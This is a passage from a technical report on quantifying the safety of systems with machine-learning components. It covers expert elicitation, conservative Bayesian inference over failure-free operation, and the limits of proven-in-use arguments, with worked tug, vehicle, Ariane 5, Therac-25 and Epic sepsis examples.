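Few experiments have tested the kind of expert judgement that safety arguments most often need. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge the probability that a safety function would fail when needed. The function came from a published case study in a nuclear research project. The experts gave their judgements at four stages: after a 20-minute presentation, after each had asked for more information, after everyone had seen all of that information, and after a Delphi phase in which they could discuss their decisions.

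Three of the 12 were doubters who gave the system a very high failure probability. The other nine were about 90% confident that it met safety integrity level 2 or better, which for a function that acts on demand means failing less than once in 100 demands. Yet the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was 1 in 100, which is the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

These two figures are compatible because the remaining doubt covers some very bad possibilities. For example, suppose an expert is 90% sure that the failure probability is 0.003, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.07. The average is

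0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.0097

and nearly three quarters of it comes from the 10%. An analyst who asks only for the most likely value will therefore miss most of the risk. Bloomfield and colleagues say that assessors already allow for this by claiming one level less than the evidence suggests. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, doubts about how the protection software had been developed led to a tenfold reduction in the claimed reliability.

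The experiment can't show whether the doubters were right, because nobody knew the true failure probability. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) compares expert estimates with a vehicle's record. Before a new robotic submarine went to sea, five experts estimated the probability of 113 faults. Brito and Chang sorted the estimates into optimistic and pessimistic sets. The optimistic set implied a 55% chance of losing the vehicle on a 20-hour trip under ice, and the pessimistic set a 91% chance. After 16 missions, the optimistic model differed significantly from the record, but the pessimistic one didn't. Brito and Chang therefore recommend using pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments.

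That conclusion is doubtful. Nine of the missions lasted about two hours or less, and four of these were half-hour tests of launch and recovery. More importantly, the experts had estimated the chance of losing the vehicle, and it was not lost on its first fifteen missions, because it set out on a sixteenth. Those fifteen missions took about 50 hours. At the pessimists' rate, the vehicle had about a 0.3% chance of surviving that long under ice, compared with about 14% at the optimists' rate. The pessimists' estimate fits the record only if lesser failures count as losses. Some of the missions may also have been easier than a trip under ice. Anyone planning to check expert estimates against later experience should decide beforehand which events will count.

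### Estimating AI risk from benchmark results

Recent studies have asked experts to estimate the probability of harm from an AI system's benchmark scores, which don't measure it directly. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, applied the IDEA protocol to cybercrime. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from a language model, if a given task was the hardest the model could solve. The five tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them.

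The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% probability without AI. For each task they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They put the probability at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Two groups of experts discussed the same material, and their views diverged. One group thought a model that could solve hard benchmark exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought it would add little, because real malware development is much messier than an exercise. More benchmark data wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because the experts disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the real task more closely, such as measuring how much people achieve with and without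 the model. The tug's manufacturer faces the same problem with benchmarks when it turns a detector's score into a miss rate for Hall A.

The panel was also very small. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues had to exclude two experts who had misread what was asked. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, so discussion can catch large errors. But a panel this small is more useful for showing why experts disagree than for supplying a number for a safety argument.

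Few experts understand both AI and the area at risk, as participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained, and collecting their judgments is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore ask language models to play the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that prompts a model with different expert profiles and averages the answers. Its developers ran four checks, including whether the model could predict how long human teams had needed for Cybench tasks and how its estimates compared with those of human experts. The actual solve times are known, but they measure how hard a task is, not how likely an attack is. The workshop participants found such work promising, but if all the profiles run on one model, they share its training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

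### Common errors and their remedies

Overconfidence is the best-documented error. O'Hagan cites studies in which as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value. About three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data scored below 0.05 for calibration. One reason may be that people don't distinguish between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked people on his courses how long to allow for a drive to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a time they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. Practice questions with feedback can help, as can asking for quarters or thirds instead of extreme percentiles. Neither makes an expert's direct estimate of a 1 in 10,000 miss rate trustworthy. It is usually better to ask about something people can observe, such as how often fitters kneel, and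 to measure the detector's miss rate for kneeling people in staged tests.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first number one hears. On ten courses, O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people for the probabilities that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims and more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. In the malware study, the starting figure of 25% may have had a similar effect, since some estimates for the easier tasks were 25.1% or 25.5%. These experts may instead have expected almost no help from the model. Some participants also felt pushed towards higher estimates because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The remedies are to ask for the extremes before the middle value, as SHELF does, and to vary the order of the questions between experts.

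Experts who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and weighting them by performance doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, averaging n equally good experts gives only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The manufacturer would do better to add a fitter and a hospital porter than three more vision engineers from the same laboratory. It should also ask each expert for sources, so that five opinions based on one paper don't count as five pieces of evidence.

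Test questions can overlap in the same way. If all ten concern near misses in one unusually quiet month, every expert will guess too high, and even a well-calibrated one will score badly. In simulations in Calleo (2026), *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes a correction, but the results for individual experts depend on how the analyst models the overlap. Choosing questions from different months, sites and subjects reduces the overlap.

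Conflicts of interest are harder to correct. The detector's developers know it best, but they also want it to go into use. Organisers can ask experts to declare their interests, let the developers present evidence while outsiders make the estimates, and publish each estimate with its reasons. Test questions offer weak protection, because a developer can answer them honestly and bias only the estimates that the safety argument uses. Hanea and Nane suggest mixing test questions with target questions, and some test questions are hard to tell from target questions if they concern results that nobody has seen yet.

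A supervised trial of a new AI system soon produces some suitable test questions, even if there seem to be none at first. Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how close they are to the target and by whether the answer already exists. For the tug, the ranking might look like this.

| Subject of the question | Answer arrives after the elicitation | Answer already on record |
|---|---|---|
| The new tug in Hall A | Emergency stops in next week's trial (best) | Emergency stops in last week's trial (acceptable) |
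| Similar tugs in a hospital | Near misses next month (acceptable) | Near misses last year (last resort) |

They recommend at least 15 test questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. Experts who have seen the trial logs can't take part in the test.

### Experts from an analogous domain

The people with the most experience of pedestrian detectors may have gained it on public roads, and nobody knows how well their judgement carries over to other settings. Hanea and Nane write that researchers have "yet to learn" how well experts extrapolate to adjacent domains, and see no reason to assume skill at one type of task transfers to another. In two studies, the experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. Strigini asked in 1996 whether an expert on the safety of electro-mechanical equipment could be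 trusted to judge software, and the question is at least as hard for machine learning.

Test questions from the analogous domain can't show whether an expert is well calibrated in the target domain. A road expert might score 0.8 on questions about cars and still be badly overconfident about Hall A, where people bend and kneel. Some studies have to rely on such questions anyway. When a known parasite turned up in an oyster species it had not infected before, researchers had to test their experts on other pairings of parasite and oyster. The tug's manufacturer can use questions from the target domain, because even a short trial in Hall A provides a few. If the road experts' 90% ranges miss most of those answers, the manufacturer should not give them extra weight for their high scores on cars.

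The manufacturer can also divide the question so that fewer people have to extrapolate. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own test questions, when a problem spans several fields. Fitters could estimate how often people kneel in the lane and how long they stay there, while vision engineers estimate how lighting and clothing affect the detector. Neither panel would cover whether the fitters will kneel in the lane more often once they trust the tug to stop.

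## How can earlier evidence and operating data be combined in one number?

Suppose a panel of experts is fairly confident in the tug's detector, and the detector then handles several thousand encounters in Hall A without a miss. Bayesian updating takes the panel's opinion as the starting belief and revises it using the trial results. As Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the result is the probability that the claim is true, which the 3/p rule can't give. The drawback is that two assessors with different starting beliefs can get different answers from the same trial.

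### Updating a belief about a failure rate

Imagine that the detector's miss rate can only be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and that the manufacturer considers the two equally likely. The chances of 500 clean encounters are then 95% and 61%, as in the earlier calculation, so after such a trial the probability of the lower rate is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 0.61

After 5,000 clean encounters, the first assessor is 99% sure that the detector is the better one, because the worse one would have less than a 1% chance of a clean record that long. A sceptic who started at 10% would be at 15% after 500 clean encounters and 91% after 5,000, so enough data brings the two assessors' estimates closer together.

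In reality the miss rate could be any number between 0 and 1. The assessor therefore needs a prior distribution, which spreads the starting belief over all possible rates. After k failures in n demands, the assessor multiplies the weight on each rate x by

xᵏ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many failures, but it can matter a lot when there are none. In their 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues compared two common priors for representing ignorance: the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. With 43 deaths, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet has at least 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers takes 6.40 billion miles with one prior and 6.33 billion with the other. With no deaths, showing that the fleet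 is no worse than human drivers takes 275 million miles with the uniform prior and about 176 million with the Jeffreys prior.

The gap can be much wider when the assessor has a definite opinion. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the tug's miss rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than claimed. If they put the other 10% on a rate of 1 in 100, 75 clean encounters will raise their confidence in the claim to 95%. If they put it on a rate just above 1 in 10,000, they will need about 8,300. Few assessors could defend either choice, but they have to make one to specify a full prior.

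Even the uniform prior contains a lot of detail that nobody has justified, and that detail can greatly reduce the number of failure-free demands required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. They then keep only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst about how belief is spread within each range. The requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where they divide the ranges.

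### Conservative Bayesian inference

In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to vehicles, the assessor states one main belief, a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε. The goal is stricter than the claim, which is that the rate is at most p. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident in the claim:

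θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This formula comes from the least favourable prior, which puts all its weight on two rates. The share θ sits exactly at ε, the rate least likely to produce a clean record among those that meet the goal. The rest sits just above p, because rates there break the claim but are still the most likely of such rates to produce a clean record. No weight lies between ε and p, where it would support the claim.

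To find the distance needed for 95% confidence, the assessor sets the formula equal to 0.95 and solves it for n:

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from converting a probability of 95% to odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal at one hundredth of that rate.

| Confidence θ that the fleet meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
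|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.94 | 18 million |
| 0.95 | None |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the system meets the goal needs almost as many miles of driving as the 275 million in the RAND study. An assessor who starts with a probability of 0.9 needs a quarter of that distance, but the driving only raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so most of the final confidence was present before the driving began. An assessor who starts at 0.95 accepts the claim without any driving.

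For the tug, with a goal of 1 in 100,000 and θ of 0.9, the same formula gives about 8,300 clean encounters, or 42 days of trials instead of 150. But no number of clean encounters will support a claim stricter than 1 in 100,000, because the assessor hasn't stated any belief about rates below the goal.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from simulation, checks on the vehicle's backup systems and the history of similar products. Their example of 0.9 assumes that a relatively simple backup without machine learning can prevent accidents when the learned part fails, and that engineers can verify the backup by conventional methods. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes a method that could provide some evidence about the learned part. The method measures how often small changes to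 an input make the model give a wrong answer, and weights the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. A panel can then turn all this evidence into a probability, as long as it doesn't use the trial results that the assessor will count later.

A track record is a more objective source for θ only if someone knows that the earlier products met the goal. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a company whose ten earlier products all met it could set θ at 11/12, or about 0.92. To show this for the vehicle goal, each product would need about 27.5 billion miles without a death, roughly a hundred times what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026, so in practice a θ of 0.9 for a car is an opinion about its design. For the tug's goal, each earlier model would need 300,000 clean encounters, which twenty tugs could log in 75 days.

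Zhao and colleagues advise against treating a falling rate of disengagements as evidence that an autonomous vehicle is safe. A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from the software. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice a danger, and they may become less alert as the software improves. The latest update may also have made the vehicle worse, and a trend based on earlier versions wouldn't show this. Zhao and colleagues would use such a trend to inform θ only if analysts cleaned the data and the forecasting method had a good record at high levels of confidence.

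If θ is too high, the final confidence figure will be too. Suppose a company sets θ at 0.9, drives 69 million miles without a death and reports 95% confidence. If the evidence justified a θ of only 0.5, the company should have reported 68%, and if it justified only 0.1, 19%. The driving record would not reveal the mistake, because a fleet that only just fails to meet the safety claim is still quite likely to drive that far without a death.

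### What one failure does

Once a failure occurs, the assessor also has to state a belief about the lowest physically possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues put this rate at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because even a vehicle with perfect software can lose a tyre.

If someone dies just after the fleet has completed its 69 million miles, the least favourable prior now has the share θ at the floor. A vehicle that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not that safe. To regain 95% confidence, the fleet needs a total of about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation for one death.

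The total of 1.56 billion miles depends on the floor, a value few people would think to question. Raising the floor tenfold reduces the total by about 211 million miles. If the floor is zero, confidence drops to zero after the first death and stays there however far the fleet drives.

### Cautious choices that give optimistic answers

Zhao and colleagues show that a worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another, and that reusing it can only err towards optimism. Suppose an assessor with θ of 0.5 has seen 130 million miles without a death and wants a cautious estimate of the average death rate. The worst-case prior for that estimate has half its weight at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles. If the assessor reuses this prior to find the probability that the rate is below 1.09, the answer is 100%, because both of the prior's points are below 1.09, but the correct worst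 case is 80%.

Fixing the fault after a failure and restarting the count from zero is also less strict than it looks. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which found it more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior in the example of 46 future demands, a developer who restarts needs another 4,602 demands without failure, while one who keeps the record needs 9,229 in total. Even if the failure came on the last demand of the first test, 4,627 would remain, and an earlier failure would leave more.

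Missing detail in the records can have a much larger effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre an autonomous vehicle proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but a log may record only that it was wrong. Working out which error occurred can take a lot of work. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

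In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in 10 billion classifications, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly weaker claim. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log would have recorded the type of error. They then suppose that one error occurs after about 900 billion correct classifications, and calculate how many more correct classifications would restore the assessor's confidence.

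| What the assessor knows | Further correct classifications needed |
|---|---|
| That an error occurred, but not its type | About 10 billion |
| The type, and that each type has a rate of at least 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| The type, but only a minimum for the two types together | No number is enough |

If 10,000 cars each ran the monitor ten times a second without a break, they would take about a day to make 10 billion classifications and about three years to make 10 trillion.

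The reason is similar to the one that applies after a death. Suppose the error was a false alarm. The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a monitor that meets the goal and makes practically all its errors by missing dangers. Such a monitor would almost never raise a false alarm, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the goal. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error can't draw that conclusion, and so ends up more confident that the monitor meets the goal.

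Probably no assessor holds this extreme belief, but Salako and Muhammad argue that an assessor who wants to exclude it needs evidence, such as records of comparable monitors making both kinds of error. The targets in the example are also illustrative. Still, the remedy is simple enough to use anywhere. When a log omits the types of error, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible combination and report the lowest result. For two errors, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

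*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) makes a related objection to using a single failure rate for all miles. Popov gives each type of road and weather its own rate and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. In his examples, which he calls contrived, even accident-free driving can make the predicted accident rate higher than it was before the test, and higher than conservative Bayesian inference predicts.

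This can happen when a trial reveals that difficult conditions are more common than expected. In the earlier example of staged tests, the tug's miss rate was about 2 in 10,000 if 1% of people were kneeling and about 6 in 10,000 if 5% were. If the manufacturer expects 1% but 25 of the 500 people in the trial are kneeling, the estimate should move towards the higher figure even if the detector saw all of them, because 25 successes hardly test the assumed miss rate of 1 in 100 for kneeling people. An assessor who records only "500 encounters, no misses" would become more confident. Salako and Muhammad reply that the conservative guarantee holds only for given evidence and a given statistical model, so an assessor who knows the conditions should include them. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the assessor still has to notice which details matter.

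### Doubts about independence

Like the 3/p rule, all these calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with one extra quantity, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the ordinary failure rate, the trials are independent. If it is higher, failures come in clusters, with long stretches without failures between them.

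In the most extreme case of clustering, every trial has the same result as the first. A system with a 10% failure rate then has a 90% chance of never failing in the test, however long it lasts. More failure-free trials can't rule this out, so even a small prior probability of clustering limits what we can conclude from them.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software has passed 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor allows even a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the best bound at 99% confidence is 1 in 10.

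The effect also grows as the clean record gets longer. The tug example uses the goal of 1 in 100,000, θ of 0.9 and a 1% probability that misses cluster.

| Clean encounters | Confidence if certain of independence | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95% | 94% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 98% |
| 300,000 | Nearly 100% | 82% |
| 500,000 | Nearly 100% | 38% |

The figures in the last column fall as the clean record grows because a detector that misses 1 person in 100,000 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500,000 encounters without a miss. A record that good needs another explanation. The detector may be better than its goal, but the assessor stated no belief about that. Salako and Zhao list less welcome explanations, such as test cases that happen to be easy or a checking procedure that misses failures. It is sensible to investigate these, for example by having someone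 kneel in the lane and checking that the log records whether the detector saw that person.

A few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the system isn't stuck in one state and that the log can record a failure. But the test has to run much longer, especially if the failures come one after another.

Software that might contain no faults is an exception. If the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, that possibility can always explain a perfect record, so confidence never falls as the record grows. This could apply to the tug's braking code, but not to its detector.

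At 8,300 encounters, a 1% doubt about independence lowers the manufacturer's confidence by only about one percentage point. Assuming independence therefore does little harm when the test is fairly short and there is good reason to expect independent trials. The assumption is most dangerous when someone uses a very long failure-free record to support a very strict claim.

### Does a single number hide too much?

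A sceptic could object that "95% confident" sounds like a measurement but depends on a series of guesses. Readers will remember the 95% but not the θ, and no percentage can account for the chance that the whole model is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues answer that the calculation is useful even when the result is disappointing, because it reveals gaps between the evidence and the claim. A written argument that "the detector was carefully developed and performed well in trials" depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Once the assessor has written them down as numbers, a reviewer can change each one and see how it affects the result. The results for the tug after 8,300 encounters are below.

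| What the reviewer changes | Lowest confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| A 1% chance that misses cluster | 94% |
| Observers notice only half of the misses | 93% |
| θ of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 68% |
| θ of 0.1 instead of 0.9 | 19% |
| One of the encounters was a miss, with a floor of 1 in 10 million | 2% |

The manufacturer should publish the whole table, because showing only the first row would justify the sceptic's complaint. Even the full table covers only the doubts that somebody thought to include. For example, it has no row for the possibility that the fitters worked more carefully than usual during the trial because they knew observers were watching.

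The table also helps the manufacturer decide what to do next. The weakest point is θ, so the reviewer should first ask why the panel chose 0.9. If the panel can defend only 0.5, the tug needs about 164 days of clean trials instead of 42.

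## When does the record of an earlier version or another site still count?

If asked why it chose 0.9, the panel will probably mention the twenty tugs of the previous model, which have worked for three years without hitting anyone. Engineers call this a proven-in-use argument, in which they accept a component because it has a long, relevant and well-recorded history of safe use. But those tugs carried an older detector, and some may have worked in other halls. Safety standards allow such arguments only under strict conditions, which a component that keeps changing rarely meets.

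### What the standards require

IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer use a component's history in place of the development process that the standard normally requires. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* calls this route 2S and full compliance route 1S, following the standard. The history can replace only the measures against design faults. According to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, the manufacturer must still calculate how often the hardware will fail at random, meet the limits on hardware architecture, and ensure that the system responds properly when it detects a fault.

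Under the standard's annex on existing software (IEC, 2000), a manufacturer may add up operating hours from several sites if they all ran the identical software version, the inputs followed a similar pattern, and an effective system recorded failures. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum a user needs, including recorded hours, firmware revision records, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and failure data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones. The user remains responsible even if a supplier does the assessment.

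ISO 26262 has its own proven-in-use argument for road vehicles. In the worked example from ISO (2012), the developer defines the component, analyses what has changed, and sets target values. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, treats service history as one of several alternative ways to meet its objectives. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) set out its service history provisions for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*.

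| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | The software version; the pattern of inputs must be similar | The component and its use, with an analysis of every change | Software under configuration control throughout, with every change identified and its effect on the record analysed; a relevant operating environment |
| How much operation | 3 million clean hours for the lowest level, 3 billion for the highest | 12 million clean hours for level A, 1.2 billion for level D | No fixed amount; it depends on the safety objectives and on the other evidence |
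| How failures must be recorded | An effective system for reporting and documenting them | Records of every reported failure that could have endangered someone | A complete error history, an explanation for any rising trend, and proof that safety problems were corrected |

The hours given for IEC 61508 are based on 95% confidence. ISO 26262 requires only 70%, so the 3 in the 3/p rule becomes 1.2.

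These amounts depend on which failure rate is put into the 3/p rule. The lowest level of IEC 61508 covers rates from one in 100,000 hours down to one in a million. The annex uses the stricter end, which gives 3 million hours. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) uses the other end, which gives 300,000. If each of the twenty old tugs ran for 4,000 hours a year, they would have 240,000 hours between them, 60,000 short of even the lower figure.

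Some standards recommend far less operating experience than it would take to demonstrate the failure rates they require. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience for its two highest safety integrity levels. A million hours without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 333,000 hours, but the highest level allows fewer than one in 100 million. A record of that size can support other evidence but can't replace it.

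Aviation rarely uses service history to certify software. Mutuel and colleagues reported in 2016 that applicants were getting no certification credit for it. Most paths through the researchers' own decision charts also end with discarding the record.

### How a learned component loses its record

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts proven-in-use arguments for machine learning in principle, but interprets the rules as requiring exactly the same software binary and chip, with a recorded history of perhaps a year or longer. It points out that these conditions can stop developers from improving a model quickly by retraining it.

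Schäbe and Braband say that even a bug fix usually turns the software into a different component. Retraining is a harder case than most bug fixes. A programmer who corrects the tug's logging code can often show that the braking code is untouched, and argue that the braking code's record still counts. But when the manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise kneeling fitters, nearly every weight may change. The new version may recognise the fitters but begin to miss people carrying large boxes, and nobody can rule this out by comparing the two sets of weights.

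Frequent updates also leave each version with too little experience. A tug that meets 200 people a day and gets a new detector every month collects about 6,000 encounters per version. If none of them involves a miss, they support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 2,000. Claiming fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters, which a fleet of twenty tugs with the same version and similar surroundings could log in eight days.

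An operating record can lose its value when a sensor is replaced, even if the software stays identical. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the camera with one that has better resolution but renders colours differently. The weights and the binary are the same, so checking version numbers would not reveal the change. But the network now receives images unlike those it received when the record was collected.

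An unannounced update by a model's supplier is worse, because the manufacturer doesn't know that its record now covers two different models. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which doesn't change after certification. If the supplier changed the model in March, a clean record from January to June covers both models in unknown proportions. The manufacturer can't discard the older part because it doesn't know where that part ends. It therefore needs either a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of any change, or its own copy of the model.

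Keeping the old version is not always safer. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their argument templates for Adelard, note that leaving a system with a critical flaw in service may be riskier than updating it, and recommend investigating both choices. A manufacturer that refuses to fix the kneeling problem to protect its record defeats the purpose of the record, which is to help show whether the system is safe.

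### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its developers had reused the position-tracking unit and its software from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband recount that the developers also tested the unit less because it had worked well on the earlier rocket.

The changed condition was the flight path. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much faster than Ariane 4, so one measurement grew too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The programmers had left that value unprotected because they correctly believed it could never reach the limit on Ariane 4. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

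The record was also short. Schäbe and Braband credit the unit with 116 error-free missions of about an hour each, but that total includes flights up to 2003, seven years after the accident. Even 116 error-free flights would support only a claim of fewer than about 1 failure in 39 flights. More flights on Ariane 4 wouldn't have helped, because none of them could have produced the value that caused the accident.

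The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its maker had reused software from an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had separate hardware interlocks to stop the beam when the settings were unsafe. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection. The Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its interlocks caught the error and the only result was a blown fuse.

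The changed condition was the missing interlocks, because the good record came from the software and the interlocks together. The same could happen with the tug. If the old model never injured anyone because its bumper cut the drive in time, its record is little evidence that a new model with the same detector and no bumper is safe.

The users also changed. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed some practice to become that fast. Schäbe and Braband assume that hospitals gave about 100,000 treatments, half of them before the first accident. Even if each treatment counted as an hour of operation, the 50,000 hours before the first accident would be only a sixth of what the lowest level of IEC 61508 requires. With that split and a constant risk per treatment, the chance of all six accidents falling in the second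 half would have been 1 in 64. This fits the idea that operators became more likely to trigger the fault as they gained experience, although the treatment numbers are guesses.

A rule in DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for air traffic systems, addresses both accidents. As Mutuel and colleagues describe it, if earlier use kept certain abnormal inputs from reaching the software, the applicant must show that the new use will keep them out too, or do extra tests.

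Software can also fail on inputs it has handled before, if they become more common. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes a hypothetical temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without failure in plants that operate at about 100°C. When the temperature occasionally rises to 500°C, the operators shut the plant down and the software restarts. A new customer's plant reaches 500°C every day and keeps running. The sensor also has a new chip that reports more errors in the heat, and because nothing restarts the software, the errors fill a small area of memory. The sensor now fails every two weeks, although its target is less than one failure in ten years.

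Every temperature was within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could call the two uses "sufficiently similar". Ladkin criticises this phrase in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and wants the distribution of inputs to be identical. That is the right condition for the statistics, but no two factory halls would ever meet it exactly, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

### The Epic sepsis model

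The patient record software that Epic Systems supplies to many American hospitals includes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model with data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals later used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. They checked the scores that the model had calculated during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 against which patients developed sepsis.

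The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time, and Epic's figures ranged from 76% to 83%. The following results are for an alert level within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Its alerts also seldom gave doctors new information. In just 183 cases, or 7% of the sepsis cases, it flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

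Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two sides defined and timed sepsis. Epic objected that the study had left out the local tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. If Epic is right, the model's accuracy elsewhere was never a good guide to its accuracy at an untuned site. Wide use was no substitute for a test either, because missed warnings are as easy to overlook as missed bleeds on brain scans. Hundreds of hospitals could therefore use the model without producing the failure records that a proven-in-use argument needs.

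In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and, according to the health news site STAT, began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes may well improve the warnings, but the Michigan figures don't describe the new version, and each hospital that follows the advice has a slightly different model with its own record.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, retested the model at Michigan. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore came from signs that the staff were already treating the patient. A hospital with less alert doctors would supply fewer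 of those signs, so the model would probably do worse there, where it is most needed.

### Between full reuse and none

Under the strict rules, a record counts in full or not at all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes using conservative Bayesian inference to give the old record partial credit. The calculation uses the assessor's stated probability that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

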